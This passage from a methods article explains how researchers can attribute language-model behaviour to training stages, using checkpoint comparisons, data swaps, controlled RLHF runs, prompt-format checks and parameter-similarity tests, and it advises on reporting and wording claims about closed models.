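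Comparing checkpoints from each training stage shows how much of that total each stage contributed. Yao and colleagues used 13 checkpoints, including the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 7B. Their set also includes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Ai2's Tülu 3 8B, which were post-trained differently from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so pretraining cannot explain any difference in behaviour between them.

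Comparing stage checkpoints has two main limits. The preference stage in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 is DPO, so comparing their checkpoints does not test training with a reward model. The stages also come in a fixed order, so the effect of DPO may depend on the SFT before it.

Chance differences between training runs also complicate comparisons, because developers usually release only one run. In Yahia and colleagues' stereotype tests, ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had similar overall scores, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, a category with only 72 sentence pairs, ranged over 19 percentage points. A change of a few points in such a category after DPO would be weak evidence that DPO caused it.

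Swapping the fine-tuning data, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases, separates the influence of the base model from that of the data. Suppose the developers of models A and B exchanged their post-training data and procedures, with these results:

| | A's post-training | B's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 80% | 65% |
| B's base model | 75% | 60% |

Changing the post-training shifts cooperation by 15 points and changing the base model shifts it by 5, which adds up to the 20-point difference between the original models. Real results rarely add up this exactly, because the same data may affect two base models differently. The design also requires access to both base models and both sets of data, which rules out closed models. Researchers have mostly used it for SFT.

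To measure how the amount of RLHF affects behaviour, researchers can train their own series of models from one SFT checkpoint, using one reward model and one set of prompts. They would save checkpoints at several distances from the start, measured in KL divergence as well as steps. Repeating the series with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. A second series with a different reward model would show whether the behaviour depends on the amount of training or on what the reward model favours. A third series should use random rewards, because Clay and colleagues found that these alone can change a model.

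This is the only one of the four designs that can directly support the claim that more RLHF causes more of a behaviour. It is also expensive, so researchers outside the large companies will mostly run it on small models. A careful series on a model with 8 billion parameters shows what RLHF can do under known conditions, but not how much RLHF a company used on a much larger closed model or which responses that company's reward model scored highly.

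### Prompts that favour one side

Comparing a matched pair of models can still mislead if the prompt suits one better than the other. Instruct models are trained with a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. A base model may not have been trained on those markers. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so the study used plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the instruct model. The word "philosophy" and its variants appeared in 34 per cent of the instruct model's answers to introspective questions and less than 9 per cent of the base model's. The study notes that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

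Using the same prompt for base and instruct models can also be unfair to the instruct models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open-weight models could keep track of a character's mistaken belief. All of them had to complete a sentence, which base models learn to do but instruct models largely do not. Because this might have disadvantaged the instruct models, the study retested 21 of them with questions in their own templates.

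A better solution is to test both models in both formats. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, switches the template on and off to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. Shapira and colleagues also crossed the two:

| Format | Base model wins for each post-trained model win |
|---|---|
| Each model in its usual format | 9.7 |
| Both with plain text | 5.0 |
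| Both with the chat template | 5.3 |

The base models won in all three comparisons, so format does not explain the direction of the result. Format may explain part of the size of the result, since the ratio fell by almost half when both models had the same format. Shapira and colleagues could not use the results from prompts in ordinary prose, because the base models gave too little probability to the words for the possible decisions.

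Multiple-choice scores can also reflect a model's preference for certain answer letters. Yahia and colleagues found a strong preference of this kind in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models during pretraining, and it persisted after post-training. On a test of social bias that spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, a model that always picks A gets a bias score close to zero and looks fair. Yao and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the options so that the right answer falls on each letter equally often.

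Park's base model chose the cautious option 49 per cent of the time. That average could mean either that the model was indifferent between caution and profit or that it was picking letters without weighing the options. Park also kept sampling the base model until it had given 50 valid answers, so the figures exclude its invalid responses.

### The wrong parent

The model that a developer releases as the "base" is not always the one from which it trained the instruct model. Yahia and colleagues discovered this with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 when they compared the parameters of its checkpoints. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and took the median over all the matching parts of the two networks:

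| Compared with OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Released base model | −0.00003 |
| Midtraining, step 1,000 | 0.973 |
| Midtraining, step 11,000 | 0.990 |
| Midtraining, final step | 0.995 |

For comparison, the similarity between the base and instruct versions was 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.987 for Llama 3.2 1B. Post-training changes parameters only slightly by this measure, so it cannot explain a value near zero, which one would expect from two networks that started from different random parameters. Yahia and colleagues concluded that the final midtraining checkpoint was the right one to compare with the instruct model, and used it in their experiments on internal mechanisms.

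A researcher who downloaded the two models with matching names would have attributed every difference between two separately trained networks to post-training. The error would be worst in studies that copy internal activity from one model into the other, because the same position in two unrelated networks need not have the same function. Behaviour might differ less if both networks had learned from similar text, but the comparison would still include differences that existed before post-training.

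The check takes little computing power, and any study of a matched pair could report it. Researchers should compare several candidates and look for the highest similarity, because a high value alone does not prove direct descent. Even the checkpoint from step 1,000 scored 0.973. Ai2 made each of the released 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base models by merging several midtraining runs. No single run leads directly to either model, so Yahia and colleagues had to choose one to represent the rest.

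Checkpoint files can also be faulty. Three early checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter model performed as if they were untrained, while those around them performed normally. Yahia and colleagues left the three out of their graphs. In a study with only a few checkpoints, the results from one faulty file could look like a sudden effect of training.

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on a closed model. Even if a company offered a base model alongside its chatbot, outsiders would have to trust the company's claim that the chatbot was trained from that base model.

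### What to report, and in which words

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model if they can, and to justify using a closed one if they cannot. Their checklist covers whether a paper's claims go beyond the outputs it collected, whether readers can obtain the identical system, and whether the authors had enough information to support their claims. Readers normally cannot obtain the identical system if the model is closed, so the paper should give the most exact version name available and the dates of the tests. Readers then know when not to expect the same behaviour.

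A paper should also report the settings that could have produced the result, including the temperature, any system prompt or tools, the full wording of the questions and the number of samples. It should explain how it handled refusals and unreadable answers. Park left Google's Gemini out of the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the scenarios. A model that refuses to choose may be the least flexible of all, in which case leaving it out makes closed models as a group look more flexible than they are.

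Claims about how a model was trained need their own sources. A paper that describes a closed model as "trained with RLHF" should cite the developer's statement, give its date, and note whether it covers the version studied. In a table of models, "unknown" is better than a guess. If the developer has confirmed only that the model was trained further after pretraining, the accurate term is "post-trained".

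The choice of verb should match the design. For a closed model, verbs that describe an observation are safe, such as "chose", "refused", "scored" and "differed". "Learned", "retained", "lost" and "became" all imply an earlier state that nobody outside the company measured. The table applies this to the cooperation game:

| Evidence | A sentence it can support |
|---|---|
| One test of two closed models | Model A cooperated more often than model B in May 2026. |
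| The same test on two dated versions | Model A cooperated less often in October than in May. |
| A verified base and instruct pair | Post-training increased cooperation in this model. |
| Checkpoints before and after one stage | DPO increased cooperation after this round of SFT. |
| Repeated RLHF runs with controls | RLHF with this reward model increased cooperation. |

Researchers who study closed models can still suggest RLHF as a possible explanation. They can fairly call a result "consistent with RLHF" if, in the same paragraph, they name the other explanations that fit, such as a more cooperative base model, different SFT data or a hidden system prompt. The suggestion is more useful if they also say what evidence would distinguish between these explanations. For models A and B, that evidence would be the cooperation rates of each base model and of each model's checkpoints immediately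 before and after RLHF.
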